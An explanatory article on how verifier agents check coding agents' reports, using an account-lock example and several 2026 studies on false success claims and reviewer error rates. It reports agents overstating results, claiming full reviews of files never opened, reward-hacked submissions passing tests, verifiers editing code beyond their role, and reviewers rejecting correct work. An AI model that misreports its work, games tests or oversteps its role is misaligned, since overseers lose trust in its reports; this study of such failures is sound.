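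Anthropic has built a check of this last kind into Claude. A reviewer re-reads Claude's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the record of what ran, and looks for mismatches, such as a result reported as computed when nothing ran. It doesn't repeat any analysis, so it can catch an invented test run but can miss a real test that checked the wrong thing, because the claim and the record agree. Each finding includes the claim, the evidence and a link to the relevant point in the session. Claude must then correct the work or explain why the finding doesn't apply, so the agent under review is the first to judge whether the finding is valid.

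*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a structured check of agents' reports with simply asking a model whether a report was honest. For the structured check, an agent extracted the checkable claims from a report, compared each with the record of the session and gave its evidence, guided by a list of common patterns. Another agent, with the same model (GPT-6 Astra) and the same material, was only asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The published rates work out to 421 of 484 unfaithful claims caught with 42 false alarms for the structured check, and 289 caught with 78 false alarms for the plain question. The comparison may overstate the advantage of the structured check, since the same researchers drew up the patterns and labelled the claims.

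### What the ratings mean

Squad rates a claim as verified if evidence confirms it, contradicted if evidence disproves it, and unverified if the agent can do neither. In practice these definitions need more detail. A claim is verified if the evidence covers all of it and applies to the current version of the code, and a serious search for a counterexample has found none. It is contradicted if at least one reliable observation conflicts with it. Every other claim is unverified, whether the evidence is missing, covers only part of the claim or comes from a check that crashed.

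The scheme comes from research on automated fact-checking. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 short claims that annotators wrote by copying or altering facts from Wikipedia. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and for the first two labels they also recorded the sentences that justified the choice. The guidelines called for caution. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. Without more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship, the right label was "not enough info".

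Thorne and colleagues also showed why a rating needs its evidence attached. Their best automatic system chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but got both the label and the evidence sentences right for only 31.87%. More than a third of its correct labels therefore came without the recorded evidence. The annotators found only 72% of the evidence that a more thorough group found, so some of those labels may have rested on good sentences that the annotators missed. A label also holds only for the source checked, so "supported" in FEVER means supported by Wikipedia, and a skeptic's "verified" can only mean verified against the code and runs it examined.

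Many claims about software cover every case of something, and for these Zhao gives an exact rule (with "supported" and "undecidable" in place of "verified" and "unverified"). Let A be the set of cases that the claim covers. The claim is

- contradicted, if the evidence shows a case in A where it fails;
- verified, if the evidence covers every case in A and the claim holds in each;
- unverified, otherwise.

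A single login route without the lock contradicts the claim that every route has it, but verifying the claim requires checking every route. Zhao's proof compares two possible worlds that leave identical records. Suppose a search of one folder finds one login route, and that route has the lock. In one possible repository, it is the only route. In another, a second route without the lock sits in a folder that the search skipped. The search output is the same in both, so the skeptic should answer "unverified", because "verified" would be wrong in the second repository and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

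*Auditable Agents* (2026), the paper that Zhao's work extends, adds that one missing field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the log contains. For example, if a log of test runs doesn't record which commit each run tested, passing runs can't verify a claim about the final version.

### Rating the account lock

| Claim | What would disprove it | What the skeptic found | Rating |
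|---|---|---|---|
| Five failed logins lock the account | The right password still works after five wrong ones | It ran a test on the final commit that sends five wrong passwords to the web login and then the right one; the service refused the login | Verified |
| The lock covers every login route | Some route accepts the right password for a locked account | It searched for every place that compares a password and found the mobile handler; the mobile route let a locked account in | Contradicted |
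| The lock ends after 15 minutes | The account opens earlier, or is still locked afterwards | The implementer's test sets the lock to 1 and waits two seconds | Unverified |
| Login is no slower than before | The new version takes longer to respond | Nobody measured it | Unverified |

Strictly, the first rating holds only for the web login, and the skeptic should write that into the claim it tested.

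If the mobile login handler's file doesn't mention the account lock, that alone doesn't contradict a claim that the lock applies to mobile logins, because the handler might call a shared function that checks it. The skeptic has to follow the calls or, better, try to log in to a locked account through the mobile route.

The rating of the 15-minute claim depends on how the test handles the clock. The implementer's test shows that a lock can expire, but not how long it lasts in the real service. If the setting counts seconds and the implementer entered 15, the test would still pass, but attackers would have to wait only 15 seconds. A better test uses the real setting and replaces the system clock with one it can move forward. The claim is verified if the service refuses the right password 14 minutes 59 seconds after the lock starts and accepts it at 15 minutes.

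Each failed login now involves an extra write to the database. That is a reason to expect a slowdown, but it isn't enough to mark the speed claim as contradicted, because the slowdown might be too small to notice.

### The same words in other tools

Other projects use similar scales but apply different tests. In the Get Shit Done workflow, the agent that checks the codebase after the plan checker has finished rates each goal as verified, failed or uncertain. According to its documentation page, *Verifier Agent*, it should not rely on the implementer's summary. It should check that the files each goal depends on exist, contain more than a placeholder and connect to the rest of the program. To stay fast, it searches files and doesn't run the application. It therefore rates a goal as verified when the parts are in place, so a web handler that locks the account after fifty failures might pass.

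Doublecheck, a plugin for GitHub's Copilot assistant, has five ratings. Awesome Copilot's *doublecheck* recommends the plugin for things like legal citations and advises against using it for code review. The plugin's "plausible" rating, for claims that fit general knowledge but have no specific source, would be harmful in code review because false reports of success are usually plausible. According to the page, "verified" means the tool found a source, which may itself be wrong.

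| Tool | Evidence supports the claim | Evidence is missing or incomplete | Evidence conflicts with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squad | Verified | Unverified | Contradicted |
| Get Shit Done verifier | Verified | Uncertain | Failed |
| Doublecheck | Verified | Plausible, unverified, fabrication risk | Disputed |
| Skeptic Verifier | Pass | Partial | Fail |
| skeptic-pass | Proven | Plausible, asserted, unfalsifiable | Contradicted |

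The columns match only roughly. Skeptic Verifier rightly returns "partial" if the environment prevents a strong check, but its worked example uses the rating differently. The claim in the example is that empty input no longer crashes a parser, and it is rated "partial" if empty input works but nobody has tried malformed input, which the claim doesn't mention. This confuses rating a claim with rating the whole change.

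Another skeptic prompt, listed on SkillsMP, uses the verdicts pass, fail and insufficient. The agent's report has one line for the evidence it found and another for the evidence that should exist but doesn't. The second line is worth copying, since the next agent can see from it what to do about the gap. For user interfaces, the agent rejects screenshots and accepts only video tied to a particular commit.

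### Claims that are hard to rate

Suppose the implementer deletes an old function and reports that no other code calls it. Finding a single caller would contradict the claim. To verify it, the skeptic must search everywhere a caller could be, including scheduled jobs, other repositories and code that builds the function's name at runtime. The Get Shit Done verifier's standard search for uses of a component covers only one folder and two file types. A match is enough to confirm that the component is in use, but an empty result doesn't rule out uses elsewhere.

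Readers of a report can't tell how far a search went unless the skeptic states its limits. The PyPI page for *claimproof*, a small library that checks agents' claims, describes a tool that opened 57,100 files from a hand-written list of locations. The result was reported as covering "every file", although another tool had found 685,507 files.

A skeptic agent needs to split a compound claim and check each part separately. In one test scenario published by Tessl, an agent has to check a claim that code retries after a server error, waits longer each time and gives up after a set number of attempts. If the code does the first two but never gives up, the whole claim is contradicted, and the implementer needs to know which part failed. The whole claim is verified only if every part is verified, and contradicted if any part is contradicted. If some parts are verified and the rest are unverified,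 the whole claim is unverified.

Some agents' messages contradict themselves. In the experiments behind *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), one agent wrote that it had implemented both functions it was asked for, but also that its own tests had failed because a package was missing. The author counted this as an over-claim because the message opened by reporting success and no hidden test passed. After rereading, the author withdrew two of 15 over-claim flags, so even a careful human reader can't always tell what an agent is claiming.

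A passing test is convincing evidence, but often for a claim other than the one being checked. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service. The test passed in 19 milliseconds and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. In another session, an agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again. The search page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect.

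*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a feature over several stages, measures how little an agent's own tests reveal. In comparisons within the same task and stage, agents whose last self-written tests passed succeeded on the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, against 47.9% for agents whose own tests failed. Even when an agent's tests covered every stated criterion, 45% of the stages failed the hidden ones. A skeptic that accepts "all tests pass" as evidence that a feature works is relying on a weak signal. (Whether it helps for the skeptic to run its own tests is a separate question, which the experiments on execution address.)

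A skeptic agent can also demand too much evidence. Yang and colleagues' detector flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because nobody had looked at the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim because the file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded and creating that file is its normal effect. How much evidence a claim needs depends on what would happen if it were wrong.

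The most serious limit is that a skeptic doesn't rate a defect that nobody made a claim about. For example, the account lock lets anyone who knows a customer's username keep that customer out indefinitely by entering five wrong passwords every 15 minutes. Nothing in the report rules this out, so the skeptic has no claim to contradict. The problem with the mobile route came to light only because the implementer claimed too much. If it had written "the web login now locks accounts", a skeptic working from the report would have verified that sentence and missed the mobile route.

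The Get Shit Done verifier partly avoids this by taking its claims from the plan. If the plan lists none, the verifier derives three to seven observable behaviours from the goal. This helps when the implementer drops a requirement without reporting it, but not when the planner missed it. A pipeline with a skeptic therefore still needs a reviewer that reads the code without a list of claims.

### How often are agents' claims of success false?

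Published figures vary widely, largely because the studies use different denominators. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions for developers' objections to what the agent had done. Yang and colleagues checked one work report from each of several hundred real sessions against the record. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review collections of files and logged which files they opened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' reports with the state of the simulated apps they had worked on. The claimproof page gives a count for coding agents, scored by the projects' own tests.

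| Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes of developer pushback that involve inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% of 16,118 |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 162 of 435 (37%) |
| Smyth and colleagues | Incomplete reviews that the agent explicitly called complete | 409 of 774 (53%) |
| Advani | Failed runs in which the agent recorded success | 1,425 of 1,879 (76%) |
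| PyPI | Confident claims of success from runs that failed the project's tests | 12,578 of 18,008 (70%) |

For everyday work, Yang and colleagues' figure is the best guide. Their sessions come from a collection of logs from early 2026 that developers agreed to publish. Tang and colleagues found that Claude models wrote nearly all the responses in it. "Unfaithful" covers both claims that the record contradicts and claims that go beyond it, so some unfaithful claims may have been true. The detector's scores imply that about 21% of individual claims were unfaithful. At nearly six claims per report, errors spread at random would have affected roughly 70% of reports, but only 37% were affected. Because the errors cluster, a skeptic agent that finds one unfaithful claim in a report has good reason to check the others more closely.

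Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved rather than invented something outright, often after real edits and passing tests. Users needed a median of three more messages to resolve each case.

The claimproof figure of 70% is harder to use because the project page names neither the dataset nor the models, and because the result depends heavily on how often the agents failed. In Advani's data on customer-service agents, 616 of 1,730 failed runs (36%) ended with a false claim of success, but another 8,146 runs succeeded. If the agents reported success in all of those, only about 7% of their claims of success were false. The 70% figure therefore suggests that most of the runs behind it failed, and it shouldn't be applied to an agent that usually succeeds.

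In the claimproof data, claims without evidence were false 83.0% of the time, and claims with evidence 69.2%. The overall rate was 69.8%, which implies that only about one claim in twenty had no evidence. A claim counted as having evidence if its text contained something like a test count or an exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. Most claims with evidence were still false, so checking that evidence is present accomplishes little unless somebody also reads it.

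Advani's 76% figure comes from GPT-4-generation models and covers only failed runs in which the agent recorded a status. In the customer-service tests, false success made up 45% and 47% of failures in two settings, but 3% in a third, where a simulated customer could check the result independently. This is consistent with the argument for independent checking, although Advani warns that one setting isn't enough to establish the cause.

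Smyth and colleagues' experiment bears directly on skeptics because its agents were reviewers. In 774 of 1,140 runs across twelve models, the agent never opened at least one file. It explicitly claimed a full review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in routine reviews. Still, if a skeptic says it searched the whole repository, the orchestrator can check that claim against a log of the files the skeptic opened.

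### What each rating should trigger

A contradicted claim goes back to the implementer with the counterexample, and the implementer can correct either the code or the claim. Sometimes only the claim needs correcting, as in one of Yang and colleagues' cases, where an agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 and the task files were fine. For the account lock, changing "every login route" to "the web login" would make the report accurate but leave the security hole in the code. If a claim restates something the user asked for, the orchestrator shouldn't accept a weaker version without asking the user.

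An unverified claim must not count as a pass. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) labels evidence as supporting a claim, undermining it or leaving it unverified. It notes that a common agent failure is not confirming that an action succeeded. If missing evidence counts in a claim's favour, the claim is approved even when the agent skipped that confirmation or the checker is broken. The claimproof page describes a scanner for leaked passwords and keys whose search locations were written for one operating system. On another system, it read no files, printed "CLEAN" and reported success.

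An unverified claim should not count as a failure either. In one of Zhao's examples, a firm lost an hour of its approval log while moving data, so nobody can tell whether a person approved a particular email. It would be wrong to call that a violation, though the lost log is a fault worth reporting separately. The skeptic should name the missing evidence and the easiest way to get it. Squad's skeptic must suggest a way to check each unverified claim, and it can investigate for at most three rounds before a person has to decide.

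Squad's file has three overall verdicts, "pass", "pass with notes" and "needs revision", but no rule connects them to the ratings of individual claims, so a report full of unverified claims could pass with notes. A team could instead require every claim taken from the request to be verified before merging. The account lock then couldn't be merged until somebody tested the 15-minute claim with the movable clock. The speed claim wasn't in the request, so the implementer could either measure the speed or delete the sentence.

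Strict rules take extra time because skeptics also doubt true claims. Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, had an agent rate 2,335 claims from fact-checking collections and return the doubtful ones to their author. It returned 1,270 of the 1,435 claims with conflicting, mixed or missing evidence, but also 295 of the 900 supported ones. None of these claims concerned code. If a skeptic had the same error rates on reports where a fifth of the claims are unsupported, about 60% of the claims it returned would be supported.

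A verified claim should include its evidence and the commit it applies to, because later changes can make it false. The claimproof library stores a fingerprint of each file that a claim relies on and marks the claim as unverified again if any of those files changes. The same will happen to the claim about the account lock when the implementer fixes the mobile route. If the fix moves the failure count into code that both handlers share, the test of the web login has to run again.

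## Do verifier agents catch the errors they are there to catch?

The skeptic in the account-lock example caught the open mobile route, but the example is invented. To find out how reliable a verifier is, researchers give it many changes, record its verdicts and compare them with the right answers. It can go wrong in two ways. Approving the lock while the mobile route is still open would be a false accept, and rejecting a lock that works on both routes would be a false reject. The corresponding rates are

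false-accept rate = wrong changes approved ÷ all wrong changes,

false-reject rate = right changes rejected ÷ all right changes.

A verifier has to keep both false accepts and false rejects low, because it could avoid either one alone by rejecting everything or approving everything.

Some papers use the same names for other quantities. *KernelAudit* (2026) tested tools that check AI-written programs for graphics processors, and its "false-accept rate" is the share of approved programs that are wrong. This was between 52% and 67% across all its test sets. It depends on how many of the tested programs were wrong, so it can't be compared with a false-accept rate as defined above. The share of wrong programs that the tools approved, which the paper calls the miss rate, was between 45% and 87% on its main set.

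The right answers must come from a source the verifier hasn't seen, usually hidden tests. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, show how much this matters. To check their grading script, they asked three models to judge 285 finished runs. When the prompt included the script's verdict, the models agreed well with one another (kappa 0.74, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Without it, kappa fell to 0.07. The script had passed 14% of the runs. Gemini-3 Flash passed 15% when it saw the script's verdict and 53% when it didn't.

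Evidence is weaker when the answer key comes from another model. *More with Less* (2026), for example, reports that the checks built into two systems for translating scientific code wrongly passed 117 of 999 programs. A DeepSeek model decided which passes were wrong, so the count also includes that model's mistakes.

### Three roles with separate permissions

TeamBench is the most detailed test of a verifier inside a team. It has 851 kinds of task, 650 of them from bug reports in open-source projects. Kim and colleagues put each agent in its own container, a sealed environment with only the files it may use. The planner reads the full requirements but can't edit or run anything. The executor, TeamBench's name for the implementer, edits and runs the code but sees only a short brief. The verifier reads the requirements, the code and the executor's test logs and writes the final verdict, but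 it can't edit the code or run commands.

In 161 of the tasks, critical requirements appear only in the full document, so the executor depends on the planner to pass them on. A script grades each submission, which passes if it meets every check. The partial score is the share of checks it meets.

Kim and colleagues ran the tasks under five conditions to see what each role contributes:

| Condition | Agents | Who reads the full requirements |
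|---|---|---|
| Solo | One agent with every permission | That agent |
| Restricted | One agent that edits and runs code | Nobody |
| Full team | Planner, executor and verifier | Planner and verifier |
| No planner | Executor and verifier | Verifier |
| No verifier | Planner and executor | Planner |

The verdicts come from a separate experiment. Three small models filled the three roles in all 27 combinations, and each combination attempted 25 tasks three times. Of these 2,025 runs, 1,083 ended with a verdict. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.

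| Verifier | Wrong submissions approved | Right submissions rejected | Share right before review | Share right among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 157 of 432 (36%) | 4 of 121 (3%) | 22% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140 of 233 (60%) | 0 of 98 (0%) | 30% | 41% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 87 of 113 (77%) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 43% | 45% |
| All three | 384 of 778 (49.4%) | 20 of 305 (6.6%) | 28% | 43% |

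Overall, the verifiers approved about half of the wrong submissions. A submission that Gemini-3 Flash approved was hardly more likely to be right than one nobody had reviewed. Rejections were much more informative, since 394 of the 414 rejected submissions were wrong.

Kim and colleagues reviewed the 384 false accepts and described three patterns. In an optimistic verdict, the verifier approves the work without opening the executor's evidence. This was most common with Haiku 4.5. In an echo verdict, the verifier repeats the executor's claim that the work is complete without comparing it with the requirements. This was most common with Gemini-3 Flash. In the third pattern, the verifier tries to rewrite the code instead of judging it.

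A separate comparison measured how much the permissions reduce verifiers' attempts to edit code. Verifiers made 256 attempts when only the prompts assigned the roles and 72 when the containers enforced them. The pass rates were almost the same, at 42.7% and 40.5%, so a team that looks only at its pass rate wouldn't notice that its verifier was also editing code.

### How far to trust the 49.4%

All three verifiers were small, cheap models that were well out of date by late 2026. They could only read, so they couldn't run a test to find out anything missing from the executor's logs.

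There was no valid verdict in 942 runs, because of timeouts, software errors or turns that never finished. Gemini-3 Flash delivered a verdict in only 199 of its 675 runs. If a missing verdict counts as a failure to approve, the false-accept rate drops from 49.4% (384 of 778 submissions) to 22.3%. The lower figure adds all 942 runs to the denominator, which assumes that every submission without a verdict was wrong. The true rate for a pipeline that blocks unreviewed work probably lies between the two.

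The grading script may be wrong in some cases. Kim and colleagues audited the 90 tasks they use to rank models, and 57 passed. To pass, a task mainly needed evidence that the script accepts at least one working solution, and models had to differ in how often they solved it. The false-accept rate on audited tasks was lower, at 38.7%, but still far too high for a verifier that decides what a team ships.

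### What an approval is worth

Suppose agents submit 100 changes, of which 60 are correct. The verifier has TeamBench's overall false-accept rate of 49.4% and a false-reject rate of 19%, which is about the highest of the three models. It approves 81% of the 60 correct changes (48.6) and 49.4% of the 40 wrong ones (19.8). About 68 changes are approved, and 71% of them are correct, so an approval raises the team's confidence in a change from 60% to 71%.

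The general formula is Bayes' rule. If b is the share of changes that are right before review, a is the false-accept rate and r is the false-reject rate, then

P(right | approved) = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)a].

It is easier to see what matters if the same rule is written in odds, meaning the number of right changes for every wrong one:

odds after approval = odds before × (1 − r) / a.

In the example the odds start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. The verifier multiplies them by 0.81 / 0.494 = 1.64, which gives 2.46, or 71%. Here is how the result changes with the two rates:

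| False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Changes approved | Approved changes that are right | Rejected changes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.4% | 19% | 68 | 71% | 64% |
| 49.4% | 0% | 80 | 75% | 100% |
| 38.7% | 19% | 64 | 76% | 68% |
| 22.3% | 19% | 58 | 84% | 73% |
| 5% | 19% | 51 | 96% | 77% |

The false-accept rate affects the value of an approval much more than the false-reject rate does. Eliminating every false reject would raise 1 − r only from 0.81 to 1, which by itself could not lift confidence above 75%. Each halving of the false-accept rate doubles the multiplier.

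The reliability of a rejection depends more on the false-reject rate. The odds that a rejected change is wrong equal the odds before review multiplied by (1 − a) / r. This becomes important when the implementer is good. If 90 of the 100 changes are right, the same verifier rejects about 17 right changes and 5 wrong ones, so more than three quarters of its rejections are mistaken.

An approval is evidence that a change is right only if a and r add up to less than 100%. At exactly 100%, the verifier approves right and wrong changes equally often. The two rates add up to 96% for Gemini-3 Flash in TeamBench and 92% for VeriMAP's checks on its harder coding benchmark.

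### Did the verifier improve the work?

Kim and colleagues tested whether a verifier's objections lead to better code, which could make it useful even when its approvals mean little. Across 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash in every role, removing the verifier raised the mean partial score by 5.5 points, and adding the planner raised it by 2.4 points. The full team scored 0.5 points higher than the solo agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

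Because an approval leaves the code unchanged, such a lenient verifier can lower the score only when it intervenes. In one task, based on a real bug in the web framework Django, the executor had a patch that would have improved the score. The verifier asked for an extra safety check, and the executor overcorrected and broke an existing test. The team scored 0.25 with the verifier and 0.33 without it. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss on easy tasks to the verifier's edits, but the containers stop those edits from taking effect, so its feedback seems the more likely cause.

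The result depends heavily on the model, because Gemini-3 Flash had the worst scores of the three verifiers on both error rates. Kim and colleagues also ran 13 models on the 90 ranking tasks. Seven solved more tasks with the verifier than without it, five solved fewer, and one solved the same number. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest, solved 34 with the verifier and 30 without. This difference is in the opposite direction from the headline result, but four tasks is weak evidence.

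Two of the seven gains look too large to come from the verifier alone. Haiku 4.5 solved 1 task without a verifier and 26 with it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 6 without and 25 with it. But Haiku solved 28 when it worked alone without seeing the full requirements, so something other than the missing review probably went wrong in the runs without a verifier.

Teams helped most on tasks where a single agent did badly. On the fifth of tasks with the lowest solo scores, the full team gained 15.7 points, and on the next fifth it gained 8.8. On each of the other three fifths, it lost between 6.8 and 10.1 points. In one success, a project in three programming languages failed to build because each language expected a different file layout. Only the requirements stated which layout was correct. The solo agent read them but spent most of its turns on the wrong part and scored 0.45. In the team, the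 planner passed on the correct layout, the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build, and the team scored 1.

Part of this pattern would probably appear even if teams had no effect, because Kim and colleagues group the tasks by the same solo scores that they then compare with the team's. After a solo agent scores low on a task through bad luck, the next attempt will tend to score higher, whether a solo agent or a team makes it. Lucky high scores will likewise tend to be followed by lower ones. A second set of solo runs would show how much of the 15.7 points this regression to the mean explains.

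The comparison between models has a similar weakness. Sonnet 4.6 solved 7.8% of tasks as a solo agent and 27.8% in a team, a gain of 20 points. But it also solved 27.8% without a team in the restricted condition, where it had less information than the solo agent. The team's gain is large mainly because the solo result was strangely low.

### People in the same roles

Kim and colleagues also had 18 people work on TeamBench tasks in 40 sessions. In 12 sessions a person worked alone, in 17 a person worked with two agents, and in 11 three people divided the roles among themselves.

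People who worked with agents mostly approved what they were given. Their sessions took a median of three minutes and involved two actions, compared with 11 minutes and six actions for people working alone and 26 minutes and 39 actions for teams. In 16 of the 17 mixed sessions, the person declared the task complete. When the researchers later ran the grading script, four submissions passed. All 11 human teams declared success, but none of their submissions passed.

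Those pass counts slightly understate how well the submissions did, because the researchers could not fully recreate the original test environment. Most submissions were also nearly complete, with a median partial score of 0.86 for the mixed sessions and 0.83 for the human teams.

In the surveys, team members rated the verifier's role slightly higher than the others and blamed a missed check for the outcome in only 4 of 32 responses. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the agents' high false-accept rate, but the surveys may undercount missed errors because people can't report errors they didn't notice. The verdicts suggest that the human verifiers were no stricter than the agents, although the study is too small to give a reliable rate.

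### Verification failures in other systems

An earlier paper, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), sorts the failures of seven multi-agent systems, including some that write software, into 14 types. The scheme, called MAST, now covers about 1,600 recorded runs. Those runs used old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7.

Verification problems account for about 23.5% of the failures. As futureagi, in *why do multi agent llm systems fail*, breaks this down, 6.2% were cases where an agent stopped too early, 8.2% were missing or incomplete checks, and 9.1% were checks that approved faulty output. (*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 21.3%, a figure from an earlier version of MAST.)

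These are shares of all recorded failures, so the 9.1% is not a false-accept rate. A system without a verifier can't have an incorrect check, and incorrect checks will make up a small share of failures in a system that fails for many other reasons. Missing checks and incorrect checks were about equally common in MAST, so adding a verifier would address only part of the problem. Still, *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that adding a check against the overall objective improved results by 15.6% in one of the MAST experiments.

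### Checking every step

If a final check comes too late, a team could check each step as it happens. *MAS-ProVe* (Venkataramani, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six multi-agent systems. At each step, the system produced three possible continuations and a verifier chose the best one. A step was a single agent's output in some runs and a full round of the system's work in others. The tasks were competition mathematics and questions that required web searches, and the main model was GPT-5-Mini.

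The three kinds of verifier were a language model that reads and judges the candidates, a reward model trained to score finished answers, and a process reward model trained to score intermediate steps. Each was compared with no verification in 36 settings, one for every combination of six systems, two step sizes and three sets of questions.

| Verifier | Average score went up | Score stayed the same or went down |
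|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 29 of 36 | 7 of 36 |
| Reward model | 22 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Process reward model | 16 of 36 | 20 of 36 |

Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that step-by-step verification doesn't consistently help. That is fair for the two reward models but a bit too pessimistic about the judge. Many of the judge's gains were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so no single one proves much, but gains in 29 out of 36 cases would be surprising if the judge had no effect. Some of its failures were large. A system in which agents debate their answers fell from 62% to 53% on one set of mathematics problems when the judge chose between full rounds. The method also requires the system to produce three candidates for every step it keeps.

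Venkataramani and colleagues say in their conference slides that verification improves stability more than capability. Most of the improvement came from questions that the system could already answer some of the time, and that it answered more reliably with a good verifier. Questions that it had failed in all three ordinary runs rarely became reliable successes, because a verifier can't choose a correct continuation if the system hasn't produced one.

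Choosing the best of three candidates is also easier than approving a single change. A judge that is too lenient can still rank the candidates correctly, whereas a lenient verifier in a review pipeline lets faulty changes through. This may be why GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, did almost as well as GPT-5-Mini as a judge. The result doesn't show that a weak model can safely approve code.

### The trade-off between the two errors

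*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models as verifiers of deceptive work. Some submissions passed the automated tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. When the verifier rejected a submission, its comments went back to the planner and the coder, which could try again. The loop allowed up to four rejections.

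Every verifier reduced the number of such submissions that the team finally delivered, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. But even these verifiers wrongly rejected some solutions that the researchers had checked by hand and found genuine. The two error rates aren't directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues count false accepts once per problem and false rejects once per submission.

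In a simpler test without feedback, the verifiers either released a submission or blocked it. Most of them made more false accepts when the prompt included a line saying that all tests had passed. The line was misleading for the faulty submissions, which would be unusual in everyday work. Still, an orchestrator that puts "all tests passed" at the top of a review request may make the reviewer less careful. The evidence is mixed. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhan and colleagues in which the same kind of message had no significant effect on two models.

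Hu and colleagues also analyse mathematically what happens when agents reuse each other's work. Whether a verifier keeps faulty submissions from multiplying depends on how often it accepts them compared with how often it accepts other submissions that pass the tests. This is essentially the ratio in Bayes' rule. A strict verifier doesn't help if it rejects good and bad work at the same rate, because the bad work still makes up the same share of what remains.

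### Newer models reject too much

Farrag's own experiment, from November 2026, has the best figures for recent models. Six models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed short Python and Java programs, each with a written requirement. After an audit of the labels, the set contained 424 correct programs and 612 with a bug.

| What the prompt asked for | Buggy programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Correct programs rejected, after relabelling |
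|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict only | 1.0% | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| A verdict, an explanation and a fix | 0.8% | 16.0% | 5.9% |

These models almost never approved a faulty program. If a verifier approved 1.0% of faulty changes and rejected 10.6% of correct ones, the team from the earlier 100-change example would be 99% confident that an approved change was correct, up from 60% before review.

The last column shows the rates after correcting errors in the original labels. Farrag found that 79 programs labelled "correct" fail on valid inputs, for example because a number grows too large for its Java type. Many of the apparent false rejects were therefore correct. The search concentrated on programs that a reviewer had rejected, so it may have missed defects in the others, and the relabelled rates could be slightly too low.

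Models differed widely in how often they rejected correct programs. With the verdict-only prompt and before relabelling, GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8% of them and GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9%. When asked for an explanation and a fix, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%, while the weaker Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. But a strong model can also be too strict. GPT-6.2 Astra, working as a coding agent with permission to run code, accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 correct ones (18.2%).

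Farrag also summarises *RTLReview-Bench*, in which twelve current models reviewed descriptions of computer circuits. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

An unnecessary rejection can do harm if the implementer obeys it. After relabelling, Farrag ran 121 fixes that reviewers had proposed for correct programs, and 35 failed the tests or did not run. The same thing happened to the Django patch in TeamBench. When the program was faulty, 93% of the proposed fixes passed the tests, so it makes sense to run the fix before accepting the objection.

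Farrag's study doesn't show that false accepts are a solved problem. Its programs are single functions with complete requirements, and most of the bugs were inserted deliberately. The reviewer also had no implementer's report to sway it. TeamBench's verifiers had to work through many files and someone else's logs. Since both the models and the tasks changed between the two studies, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better models.

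Results are worse on harder material. Even at their best, the tools in *KernelAudit* missed nearly half of the faulty programs, and in *VerifierBench* (2026) the checking programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote rejected 545 of 1,566 valid cases.

The account lock resembles the TeamBench tasks more than Farrag's short functions. A verifier can judge a short function by reading only that function, but to judge the lock it first has to find a mobile login handler that the change didn't modify.

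## Does running the code make a verifier more reliable than reading it?

TeamBench's verifiers could read code but not run it, so none of them could have started the login service and tried the mobile route. Experiments mostly support letting verifiers run code, but the benefit depends on what they run and where the expected result comes from. In one experiment, a coding agent fixed fewer bugs after another agent gave it tests, because the tests were poor.

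### An argument, a citation and a run

A verifier can back its verdict with reasoning, with a pointer to specific code, or with the result of running something.

| Evidence | Example from the account lock | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | The handler counts failures and refuses login at five, so the account locks | Something about every possible input, if each step is right | Whether each step is right |
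| Citation | A particular line of the web handler resets the count after a successful login | That the line exists, which a reader can confirm in seconds | Whether the program ever reaches the line, and whether other code undoes it |
| Run | Five wrong passwords, then the right one, and the service refuses the login | What this version did with that input | What it does with any other input |

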